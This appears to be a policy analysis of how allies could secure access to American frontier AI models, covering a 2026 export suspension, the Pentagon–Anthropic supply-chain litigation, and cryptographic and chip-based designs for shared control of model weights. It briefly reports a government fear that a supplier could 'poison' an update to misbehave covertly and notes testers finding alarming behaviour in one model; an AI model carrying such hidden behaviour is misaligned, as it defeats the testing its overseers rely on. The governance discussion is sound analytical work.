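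Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the flaw was, because the government did not publish its evidence and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the flaw down. The suspension was short, but officials might have lifted the order either because the danger was small or because someone had reduced it. While the order was in force, the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to assess the severity of such flaws.

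In any case, the order did not fit the stated concern well. It would have left American criminals with access, although a jailbreak works equally well for them, while cutting off millions of foreigners with no interest in hacking. Anthropic's complete shutdown dealt with the danger better than the order did. The government's best defence is that it feared hostile states more than criminals and that export controls let it act within days of the release.

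RUSI objects less to government control than to the way Washington exercised it. Ten days before the directive, the White House issued an executive order asking companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. Cooperation was voluntary, but the threshold for which models were covered was classified. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law. Allies have no comparable text showing when they might lose access to an American model.

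### How allies could make access safer

President Emmanuel Macron responded with the idea of "trusted partners", under which Washington would take a country's standing as an ally into account when deciding who could use advanced models. The June directive had made no such distinction, treating a British civil servant the same as a Russian hacker. A list of exempt countries, agreed in advance, would at least have spared Britain from having to request an exemption in the middle of a crisis. But the United States would presumably write the list and could remove a country from it. Trusted status would make a sudden loss of access less likely, but the ally would still have no means of preventing one.

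Another proposal was to offer the United States computing power in return for access. AI companies need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, so an ally with spare data centres would have leverage, because it could threaten to withdraw them.

The strength of that threat depends on how much computing the ally uses itself. Suppose it provides 8% of a supplier's capacity and its own citizens use 5%. If the supplier cut them off and the ally took back its data centres, the supplier would lose the 8% but no longer need the 5%, for a net loss of only 3%. An ally that provided no more than it used would have no leverage of this kind. Another difficulty is that the loss would fall on the company, while the decision in June came from the Commerce Department. The company would have a strong reason to lobby for its foreign customers, but no power to overrule the department.

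Other governments and companies would rather build their own models, in some cases together with other countries. The European Commission has announced measures to support European AI tools and the infrastructure for advanced models. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans what it calls the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Chile's president announced a Latin American model, Latam-GPT, in February, well before the suspension.

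This is close to de Gaulle's answer to his dependence on American warheads, and it has the same advantage that no foreign government can switch the result off. The drawback is quality, since a national or regional model that is a year behind may be good enough to translate documents but not to find software flaws before an attacker with a better model does. RUSI doubts that these projects will bring full independence, though it thinks they matter politically.

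Countries can also download a model whose developer has published the weights. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, so the user has assured access to that version, but the developer can stop publishing new ones.

The cheapest precaution is to keep a contract with a second supplier. If each supplier had a 10% chance of suspending service in a given year, and the two decisions were independent, the chance of losing both in the same year would be 1%. But two American companies answer to the same Commerce Department, and if their decisions had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would rise to 5.5%. A second American supplier therefore protects an ally well if one company decides to suspend service, but much less well if the US government orders a suspension.

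Suppliers can also make promises, as Microsoft did when it told Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. Such a promise is worth having, but courts may be too slow to prevent the damage. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and had a preliminary injunction by about 27 March. That is very fast for a lawsuit, but the wait was as long as the whole June suspension.

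### The Pentagon as the customer

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

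In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force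 it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to do without. They also show how much more power the Pentagon had than an allied government would, since a country such as Germany cannot compel an American company to supply it.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Trump wrote that the government did not need Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out, which suggests that replacing it was not easy. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon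 official who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him a revised contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### What Anthropic could do to a delivered model

Michael had set out the case for the designation in a four-page memorandum two days earlier. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that the phrase referred to a meeting in December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions.

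A commander under attack would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. It resembles the American release of a nuclear weapon to an ally, except that the US military would have been waiting for permission from a private company. But the call would have applied only to exceptions, and Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in the decisions.

Anthropic also could not have enforced its prohibitions. It presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that after handing a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Its veto over surveillance and autonomous weapons depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, much as Britain's say over the cruise missiles at Greenham Common had depended on an American promise.

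The government's argument changed as this became clear. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from new versions. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" an update, meaning train it to misbehave in a hidden way.

A more serious concern is that a supplier shapes how the next version behaves, and nobody can establish how it will behave just by inspecting the weights. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it, but a test can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The Pentagon could also keep the old version, but it would then fall behind. Yet this concern applies to every AI company, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining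 argument was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted, mainly because of what the company had said in public.

| Power | Who held it | What happened in 2026 | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a model that customers reach over the internet | Anthropic, acting under a US government order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline in June | The US government, by lifting the order |
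| Shutting down or changing a copy on Pentagon systems | Not Anthropic, on the unrebutted evidence | Nothing | Does not arise |
| Prohibiting certain uses by contract | Anthropic | It kept two prohibitions | The Pentagon, by ignoring them or changing supplier |
| Changing how the next version behaves | Anthropic | No evidence of sabotage | The Pentagon, by testing the new version or keeping the old one |
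| Excluding the supplier | The Pentagon | It removed Claude from its supply chain | The courts |

Foreign customers in June had much more reason to fear a shutdown than the Pentagon did, because they were using Anthropic's service, while the Pentagon had its own copy of the model. The order applied by nationality, but it could be enforced within hours because the customers did not have the weights.

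### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
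| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes, in effect | No |

In California, Judge Lin ruled that the statute was aimed at hidden sabotage and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process. The government conceded that Hegseth's order to contractors had no legal basis. The Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

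The appeals court had already shown more sympathy for the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach". The Pentagon reviewed its decision and reaffirmed it in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

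Katsas wrote the September ruling and Rao joined it. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Much of the case depended on the meaning of two verbs. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. It held that neither verb required a bad motive, and that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Henderson answered in her dissent that Congress had been thinking of "nefarious actors" who work by deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable counts as a supply-chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic,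 makes the same criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Because the statutes are worded differently, both courts could be right about what each law covers. Their constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, since Lin found that the government had violated the Constitution and the appeals court found that it had not. The majority has a point that a soldier whose software won't carry out an order is in the same trouble whether the supplier acted from malice or from principle. But a supplier that announces its restrictions, unlike a saboteur, lets the customer plan around them or buy something else. A rule that treats the two alike gives suppliers less reason to be open about the control they keep.

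On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court rules, Claude stays out of the Pentagon's supply chain, although other parts of the government have been keen to use Anthropic's models. NASA began deploying Mythos in April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

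The September ruling applies only to American procurement, but a European defence ministry could borrow its reasoning. If a supplier's power to withhold or change a model is a security risk whatever the motive, then American models are a risk for every foreign government that relies on them. The ministry would also have better evidence than the Pentagon had, because foreign customers actually lost access in June.

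## Building a two-party lock for model weights

Anthropic could not switch off the Pentagon's copy of Claude, but it could cut off foreign customers within hours because they did not have the weights. Researchers have proposed several designs between these two cases, in which the host would store the weights in its own data centre but nobody could run them without the consent of the supplier, or of both the supplier and the host.

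In all these designs, the host's veto covers only the locked copy. The supplier presumably keeps the original and can run it at home without the host's consent.

### Permissive action links as a precedent

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that several parties could share control of the "start switch" for risky training runs. AI chips would begin a job only after each party had signed it with its own cryptographic key. The signers might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper calls the idea speculative and says only extreme dangers might justify it. It cites permissive action links (PALs) as a precedent, describing them as needing "multiple authorized individuals" to unlock a weapon. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) repeats the comparison.

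The comparison between a permissive action link and a two-party lock for model weights is partly wrong, because the link enforced one government's veto, however many people it took to open it. The dual key on Thor missiles is a better precedent for control by separate institutions.

Model locking, as described in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), is closer to a PAL because the decision belongs to whoever holds the code. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training. Researchers could still train and test the model, but nobody could use it outside authorised chips until an oversight body granted the key.

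Sastry and colleagues also warn that, although requiring several signatures makes it harder for one reckless actor to impose risks on everyone else, it could "concentrate enormous power" in the hands of each party with a veto. A supplier or host could withhold its signature to win a concession on trade or military bases. Signers would also need to know enough about a job to judge it, but the details might be a company's trade secrets. One possible answer is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

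### Splitting the key

The simplest two-party lock encrypts the weights and divides the key between the supplier and the host. Suppose one weight is the number 38 and the key is 71. To encrypt the weight, the supplier adds the key and keeps the last two digits. Since 38 + 71 = 109, the file in the host's data centre contains 09. The supplier then picks a random number between 00 and 99, say 46, as its own share of the key. The host's share is 25, because 46 + 25 = 71.

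The host now has 09 and 25. If the supplier's share were 00, the key would be 25 and the weight 84. If it were 01, the key would be 26 and the weight 83. Each of the 100 possible shares gives a different weight, and all are equally likely, so the host has learned nothing about the weight. Someone who stole the supplier's 46 would likewise learn nothing about the key. With both shares, the parties can add 25 and 46 to recover the key, 71. They then subtract it from 109 (the 09 in the file with its dropped hundred restored) to get the weight, 38.

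A real system would encrypt all the weights with a standard cipher and one much longer key, but could split that key in the same way. If either party withheld its share, the file would stay unreadable, so the host could block decryption but could not guarantee its own access.

This veto works only once. Whoever combines the two shares can keep the whole key, along with the decrypted weights. If the host combines them, it has assured access from then on, and the supplier can no longer veto its use of the weights.

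The parties can also divide a key so that only some of the shares are needed to rebuild it. In Shamir's secret sharing, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets one point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the supplier gets 10 at step one, the host 13 at step two and a third country 16 at step three. Any two parties can draw the line and trace it back to 7. One party alone can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use a form of arithmetic that makes every possible key equally likely to someone with only one point.

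The way the parties distribute the shares determines what the host gets.

| Shares | Who can open the weights | What the host has |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier and host hold one each; both needed | The two together | Veto |
| Supplier, host and a third country hold one each; any two needed | Any two of them | Neither veto nor assured access |
| Supplier holds one, host holds two; any two needed | The host alone | Veto and assured access |
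| Supplier and host each hold the full key | Either alone | Assured access |

A host worried about a change of policy in Washington might like a lock that any two of the host, the supplier and a third country can open, if it trusted the third country to side with it. But the supplier and the third country could then open the host's copy of the weights without the host's consent.

### Releasing the key only to attested chips

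To make the veto last, the parties have to combine their shares somewhere neither of them can read the result. Some chips have a protected area, called an enclave, whose memory is closed even to the people who operate the machine. These chips can also perform remote attestation, which means producing signed evidence of which program is running inside. Unlocking a model would then take four steps:

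1. The data centre loads an agreed program into the enclave.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it with a key built into the hardware.
3. The supplier and the host each check the signature and the fingerprint.
4. If satisfied, each sends its share to the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave combines the shares and decrypts the weights inside.

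*EigenAI* (2026) describes a system of this kind, though its key protects users' data rather than weights. Several holders keep shares of the key, and a protected enclave rebuilds it only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Nvidia's H100 chip already has such enclaves, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) called their use for shared control of a model hypothetical.

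Both parties have to provide their shares again after each restart, so either can veto any restart and neither is assured of access. Withholding a share would not stop a model that was already running, so the agreed program could shut down unless it received a new signed permission from each party every hour.

General Lyman Lemnitzer worried that with PALs, a broken connection could disable a weapon as surely as a refusal. Requiring frequent permissions to run a model creates the same risk. If each hourly message from the supplier had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting lost, the model would stop by accident about nine times a year. The program could wait for several missed messages before shutting down, but the host could then keep using the model for several hours after a real refusal.

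Attestation also protects the host. The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might tamper with an update to Claude. If the fingerprint covered the weights as well as the program, a host could test each new version before releasing its share, and could be sure that the version running was the one it had tested. The fingerprint would not reveal a hidden flaw that the tests had missed.

The supplier's veto has a similar limit. The supplier can refuse to let the model run, but once it is running, the host can submit any query the agreed program accepts. To prohibit particular uses, the supplier would have to write restrictions into the program, and the host would have to accept them.

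Encryption can also tie the weights to particular machines. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security hardware for AI chips that encrypts weights before they leave a device, possibly so that only specified other devices can decrypt them. Someone who copied the files from the host's data centre would then be unable to use them.

With this protection, a supplier could offer assured access without giving up all control. It could let the host unlock the model with its own key alone, but only on the specified chips and in the agreed program. The host could use the model whenever it liked, without the supplier's approval, but could not copy the weights elsewhere or retrain them. This might suit a supplier that worried more about theft than about how its ally would use the model.

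*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which running a program inside an enclave slows it by less than 7%. But according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), current enclaves were not built to withstand sustained attack by highly capable adversaries. The paper recommends developing a tamper-proof module that would store the weights and do all the computing inside.

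### Chips that need a renewed licence

The supplier can also put the lock on the chip itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a licence allows a certain amount of computing, a meter counts how much the chip has done, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the allowance runs out.

James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a way to do this by changing the chip's built-in software, and a manufacturer might be able to send the change to chips it has already sold. The design counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second, for example, would need a licence for about 3.9 quadrillion cycles to run for 30 days.

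The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature, so the host cannot forge a licence. Each licence also names a particular chip and has a serial number that must be higher than the last one that chip accepted, which prevents the host from using the licence on other chips or reusing it. Licences can arrive by any channel, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out, so the system would work in a military data centre with no internet connection.

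If the issuer refuses to renew, the chip keeps working until it has used up its allowance, so the length of the licence determines how quickly a veto takes effect. Suppose foreign hosts had been running Anthropic's models on licensed chips in June 2026, and the US government had blocked all renewals for the 18 days of the suspension. If the chips ran constantly on 30-day licences with evenly spread renewal dates, 60% would have stopped before the suspension ended. With 90-day licences, only 20% would have. A host could also save its allowance for urgent work. At a tenth of normal use, 15 days' worth of computing would last 150 days.

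Longer licences therefore give the host something like temporary assured access, but they would give the same access to anyone who seized the chips. A single issuer has a veto much like that of the government holding the PAL codes, except that the chip locks itself again when the licence expires. The host gains no new veto, though it can always turn the machines off if it runs the data centre. If the supplier ran the data centre, the host would need its own licence key to have a veto. O'Gara and colleagues list licences issued jointly by several parties as a subject for further research.

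A chip licence also doesn't stop the host from running the same weights on chips that need no licence. To prevent that, the supplier would also have to encrypt the weights so that only the licensed chips could decrypt them.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stricter system in which a regulator approves every job before a chip will run it. If the supplier approved the jobs instead, it could object to particular uses rather than only to continued operation. But it would also learn a lot about what the host was doing, which a defence ministry would probably find unacceptable.

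Licences can favour the host instead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so all of them would have to agree before anyone could disable it. A host that was one of those states could assure its own access by licensing its own chips. Otherwise, it would need only one willing issuer. If there were three issuers, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing, the chance of all three refusing would be 1 in 1,000, or higher if they tended to refuse the same customers.

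The same work suggests that chips could permanently allow certain jobs once particular authorities had approved them, such as running a model they had confirmed to be safe. This too would give a host assured access, but only to that model. The supplier could not withdraw its approval if someone later found a dangerous jailbreak.

Whoever can change a chip's rules can also change who holds a veto, because an update can alter which signatures later updates need. A host should therefore insist that no update take effect without its own signature. But a state that secretly found a way around the rules could then refuse to sign the repair and remain the only one not bound by them.

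Even a well-designed system might find few buyers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a warning by Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware, that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries.

### Dividing the model itself

The parties could divide the weights instead of a key. Under the agreements Canada discussed in 1962, the United States would have kept one essential part of each nuclear weapon on its own soil. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposes something similar for neural networks, which process information in a series of layers. In the paper's example, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the resulting numbers to Bob, who finishes the calculation. During training, Bob also sends back the corrections Alice needs to adjust her layer.

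Neither party can use the model without the other, so a host in Alice's position would have a veto over every calculation but no assured access. The drawback is that the parties have to stay connected. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token has to pass through all the layers. If a message took 50 milliseconds to go from one party to the other and back, the model could write at most 20 tokens a second, even if the computing took no time.

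Bob might also try to rebuild Alice's layer. To find out how hard this would be, Martic and colleagues trained several networks, replaced the weights in one part with new starting values, and retrained them until they performed as well as before. They measured the difficulty as the amount of retraining divided by the amount of original training. A result of 0 would mean that Bob could replace the missing part without any training, and 1 that replacing it would take as much training as building the whole network from scratch.

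Two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet50, needed about 40% of the original training to recover fully. Partial recovery often took much less. The number of missing weights made little difference, so a supplier could not make its lock much stronger just by withholding a bigger layer. Networks that had learned to play video games were harder to repair, because a damaged network played badly and so produced poor data to learn from. When the researchers let one such system keep its records of earlier play, repair became much easier.

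The 40% is an upper limit on the difficulty, since a faster method may exist. Martic and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had all the training data, but did not assume that it had records of the missing layer's inputs and outputs. In a real arrangement the host might have months of such records for the supplier's part, and could train a replacement to imitate it. The supplier's veto would therefore probably weaken the longer the two sides cooperated. The experiments also used small networks that predate large language models, so the percentage may be quite different for a current model.

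### Computing on weights nobody can read

Cryptography can let two parties share control of a model without trusting a chip or relying on a layer being too expensive to rebuild. In secure multi-party computation, each party holds a random-looking share of every weight, and the parties calculate with their shares without putting the weights back together.

The supplier and host can multiply a weight by an input without either of them seeing the weight. For example, a weight of 12 can be split into 47 for the supplier and 65 for the host. These add up to 112, and the last two digits are 12. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each party multiplies its own share by 3 and keeps the last two digits. The supplier gets 41 and the host gets 95. These add up to 136, and the last two digits are 36, which is 12 × 3.

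Other steps in a language model, such as comparing numbers or turning scores into probabilities, are harder because the parties have to exchange many messages, which takes up much of the time. If either party stops, the calculation stops and the other is left with meaningless numbers. Each party can therefore block the model's use at any step, but can't guarantee its own access. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, point out that this creates a technical barrier to misuse, whereas a contract can only provide for penalties afterwards.

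Homomorphic encryption lets one computer work alone on data that stays encrypted throughout. The host could run an encrypted model by itself, but the answer would also be encrypted. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* explains that the parties could set up the encryption so that reading a result required all of their private keys. The supplier could then refuse to help decrypt an answer, so both sides would again have a veto. The supplier would have to check what it was decrypting, because a dishonest host could submit the encrypted weights as an answer.

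Both methods are still far too slow for the largest models. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems published since 2022. The largest model any of them had run under conventional cryptographic protection, in 2024, had 13 billion weights, while leading models now have more than a trillion. Das and colleagues used the published results to project how long larger models would take to produce one token.

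| System and method | Models with 7–13 billion weights | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties, plus a dealer who prepares keys | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA: three parties | 3 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee: two parties, mixed methods | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| NEXUS: homomorphic encryption, one request at a time | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours |

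At these speeds, a 100-token answer from a model with 70 billion weights would take SIGMA about three hours and BumbleBee more than nine days. SIGMA's times also exclude the preparation of about 1.4 terabytes of keys, and two governments using it would need a dealer they both trusted. The rows are not directly comparable because the systems make different assumptions. Das and colleagues could directly compare only one pair among the 62 systems. They estimated the overhead of private computation at 70 billion weights to be between a thousand and a hundred thousand times ordinary computation.

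Newer results are faster, but many solve a different problem. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a model with 8 billion weights on a 128-token input in 366 seconds, using a single H100. Their system hides the user's question from the company running the model, but the company's computer holds the weights unencrypted. If that computer were in the host's data centre, the host could copy the weights.

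Writing a whole answer under encryption is harder than processing one input, because the computer has to choose each token without being able to read it. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, did this with GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. After their improvements, each token took 544 seconds, down from 4,715, and the model needed 77 minutes to process the question before it could start answering.

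Most of these systems also assume that the parties follow the rules and only try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Das and colleagues found that 55 of the 62 make this assumption and only four are designed for a party that cheats. Two allies might accept that assumption in peacetime, but a supplier wants a lock mainly in case the host stops cooperating. For now, two governments that wanted to share control of a leading model and run it at a usable speed would have to rely on attested chips, and therefore on the company that made them.

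## Applying the nuclear record to a shared AI model

Keys and codes let the United States share nuclear weapons without giving up control, and attested chips might do the same for a model's weights. But models differ from warheads in how people use, steal and replace them, so an arrangement that worked for bombs could work badly for AI. Four differences matter most.

| Difference from a warhead | Supplier's hold | Host's fear of being cut off |
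|---|---|---|
| A model is worth having only if people use it daily | Stronger | Stronger |
| Anyone who has the weights can copy them | Weaker, and one leak can end it | None for a version the host can run freely; otherwise stronger, because suppliers share less |
| A model ages | Stronger over the years | Weaker at first, stronger later |
| The supplier may be a company | Weaker for the company, stronger for its government | Stronger |

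### Daily use

The American bombs at Büchel can deter an attack for decades without leaving their vaults. If the president secretly decided to withhold their codes for a month, nobody in Germany would notice. By contrast, a power company that used an AI model to look for flaws in its software would notice within hours if its access were suspended.

Military intelligence is a closer comparison. When the United States briefly stopped sharing battlefield intelligence with Ukraine in March 2025, Ukrainian forces suffered immediate setbacks, according to *Europe talks nuclear weapons after US delivers reality check* (Doyle, Palasciano and colleagues, 2026).

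Denis Healey's rule of thumb was that a 95% chance of American retaliation was enough to reassure Europeans, but an AI model that works 95% of the time may not reassure them. A service that stops for 18 days, as Anthropic's newest models did in June, still runs for 95% of the year. Yet Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban behind the stoppage showed the danger of relying on American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*.

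Satellite navigation may be a better precedent than nuclear weapons. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that the United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that this possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo. A leading AI model is harder to duplicate, because the hardware and energy cost of training one has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

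The host of a shared AI model has better evidence than a nuclear ally does, because it uses the model daily and can see whether the supplier is keeping its promise. No ally has ever seen a US president decide whether to release a bomb in a war.

### Copying

Unlike the theft of a US bomb, which leaves the United States with one missing weapon to look for, copying a model's weights takes nothing away from the owner. The owner may not notice the theft before the thief passes on the file.

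Each new host therefore adds to the risk for the whole arrangement. Suppose 20 hosts have copies of the same model, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 33%, and any leak could end the supplier's control everywhere. If the hosts had bombs instead, with the same chance of theft, the supplier would lose only the weapons at one base in each theft.

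Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can withhold hardware much more easily than data or trained models, so the supplier can keep some control through the chips. The developer of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. That would stop most individual thieves from using a stolen model of that size, but not a government.

### Ageing

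A well-maintained bomb can still destroy its target after 30 years, but a model loses much of its advantage far sooner because developers keep finding ways to match it with less computing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model two years later would take about an eighth of the computing it originally required.

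Because AI models become outdated, a supplier can exercise a slow veto by withholding new versions, much as the United States could over Britain's Thor missiles by withholding spare parts. A host that is cut off can still use an older model for a while. Ageing also limits the harm if a model is stolen.

Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that countries cannot stockpile AI capability, but Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights of an open model and enough chips to run it. Both can be right, because a government can store only models that already exist.

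The stored model may also be weaker than the leading models from the start. In July, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. On average it reached step 17, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. A defender relying on a weaker stored model could face attackers with better tools.

### A company between two governments

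In NATO, the government that signed the agreements also controlled the warheads. A host that contracts with an AI company could lose service through a decision by either the company or the company's government. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that in a given year the company had a 3% chance of suspending service by its own choice and its government had an independent 5% chance of ordering it to. The host's risk of losing service that year would be nearly 8%.

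The June order showed that a company's wish to keep its customers does not bind its government. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls but kept the power to withdraw access. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a company's obligations to its shareholders and creditors make its assurances even less credible than a state's.

### Nuclear institutions proposed for AI

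*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software, develops quickly and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it can reveal that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study nuclear institutions, but it doesn't show that AI governance should copy them.

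Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explores four institutions that could build on one another:

1. national rules for the largest training runs;
2. an international agency to set standards and inspect data centres, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency;
3. an agreement to sell the best AI chips only to countries that meet those standards, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty;
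4. a joint project to build advanced AI, led by the United States with its allies and private companies.

The chip agreement would benefit from ageing, because a country that had hoarded chips would soon need newer ones.

The joint project comes closest to nuclear sharing. It could send a model's weights to licensed bodies in allied countries, which would adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations under inspection. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by measuring what remains, but they can't detect copied weights this way because copying a file leaves the original intact. Belfield wants monitors to prevent copying at the licensed bodies, so the plan would depend much more on security than on accounting.

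Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions in the joint project, while allies could raise objections or leave. That would give them about as much say as the Nuclear Planning Group gave its members during the Cold War. The allies would have some leverage because companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are essential to making advanced chips. But Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies could risk using it, since they rely on the United States for defence against China. Belfield ranks the joint project above a private or purely national one on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility.

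Hatz also discusses Ding's 2024 study of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. The more complex the technology, the more trust the two sides needed, because working together could expose secrets. Permissive action links for AI would have the same problem. A host would want to inspect the chips and software before trusting the lock, and the supplier might not want to show them.

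Other proposals would make countries less dependent on a supplier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) favours a partnership of countries to build advanced AI together. A proposal from Uppsala University (2026) supports the same idea because a model, unlike a warhead, can misbehave on its own. Testers found alarming behaviour in Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July. Access to a model therefore does not make a country safe, but a partner in its development would have more say over how it was trained and tested. The main obstacle is scale, since Europe has only about a tenth of America's computing capacity for AI.

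A cheaper option, described in Lawfare, is "AI latency", in which a country would keep the people, computers and data it needed to build a "good enough" model quickly if it lost access to the best ones. This would suit a country that expected a long cut-off and could manage until its own model was ready, but it would not help a hospital that needed a model on the first day.

### A hypothetical agreement

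In an invented example, a company places its newest model, in encrypted form, in a data centre owned by a friendly foreign government. That government's agencies use the model every day to find and repair flaws in the software that runs hospitals and the power grid.

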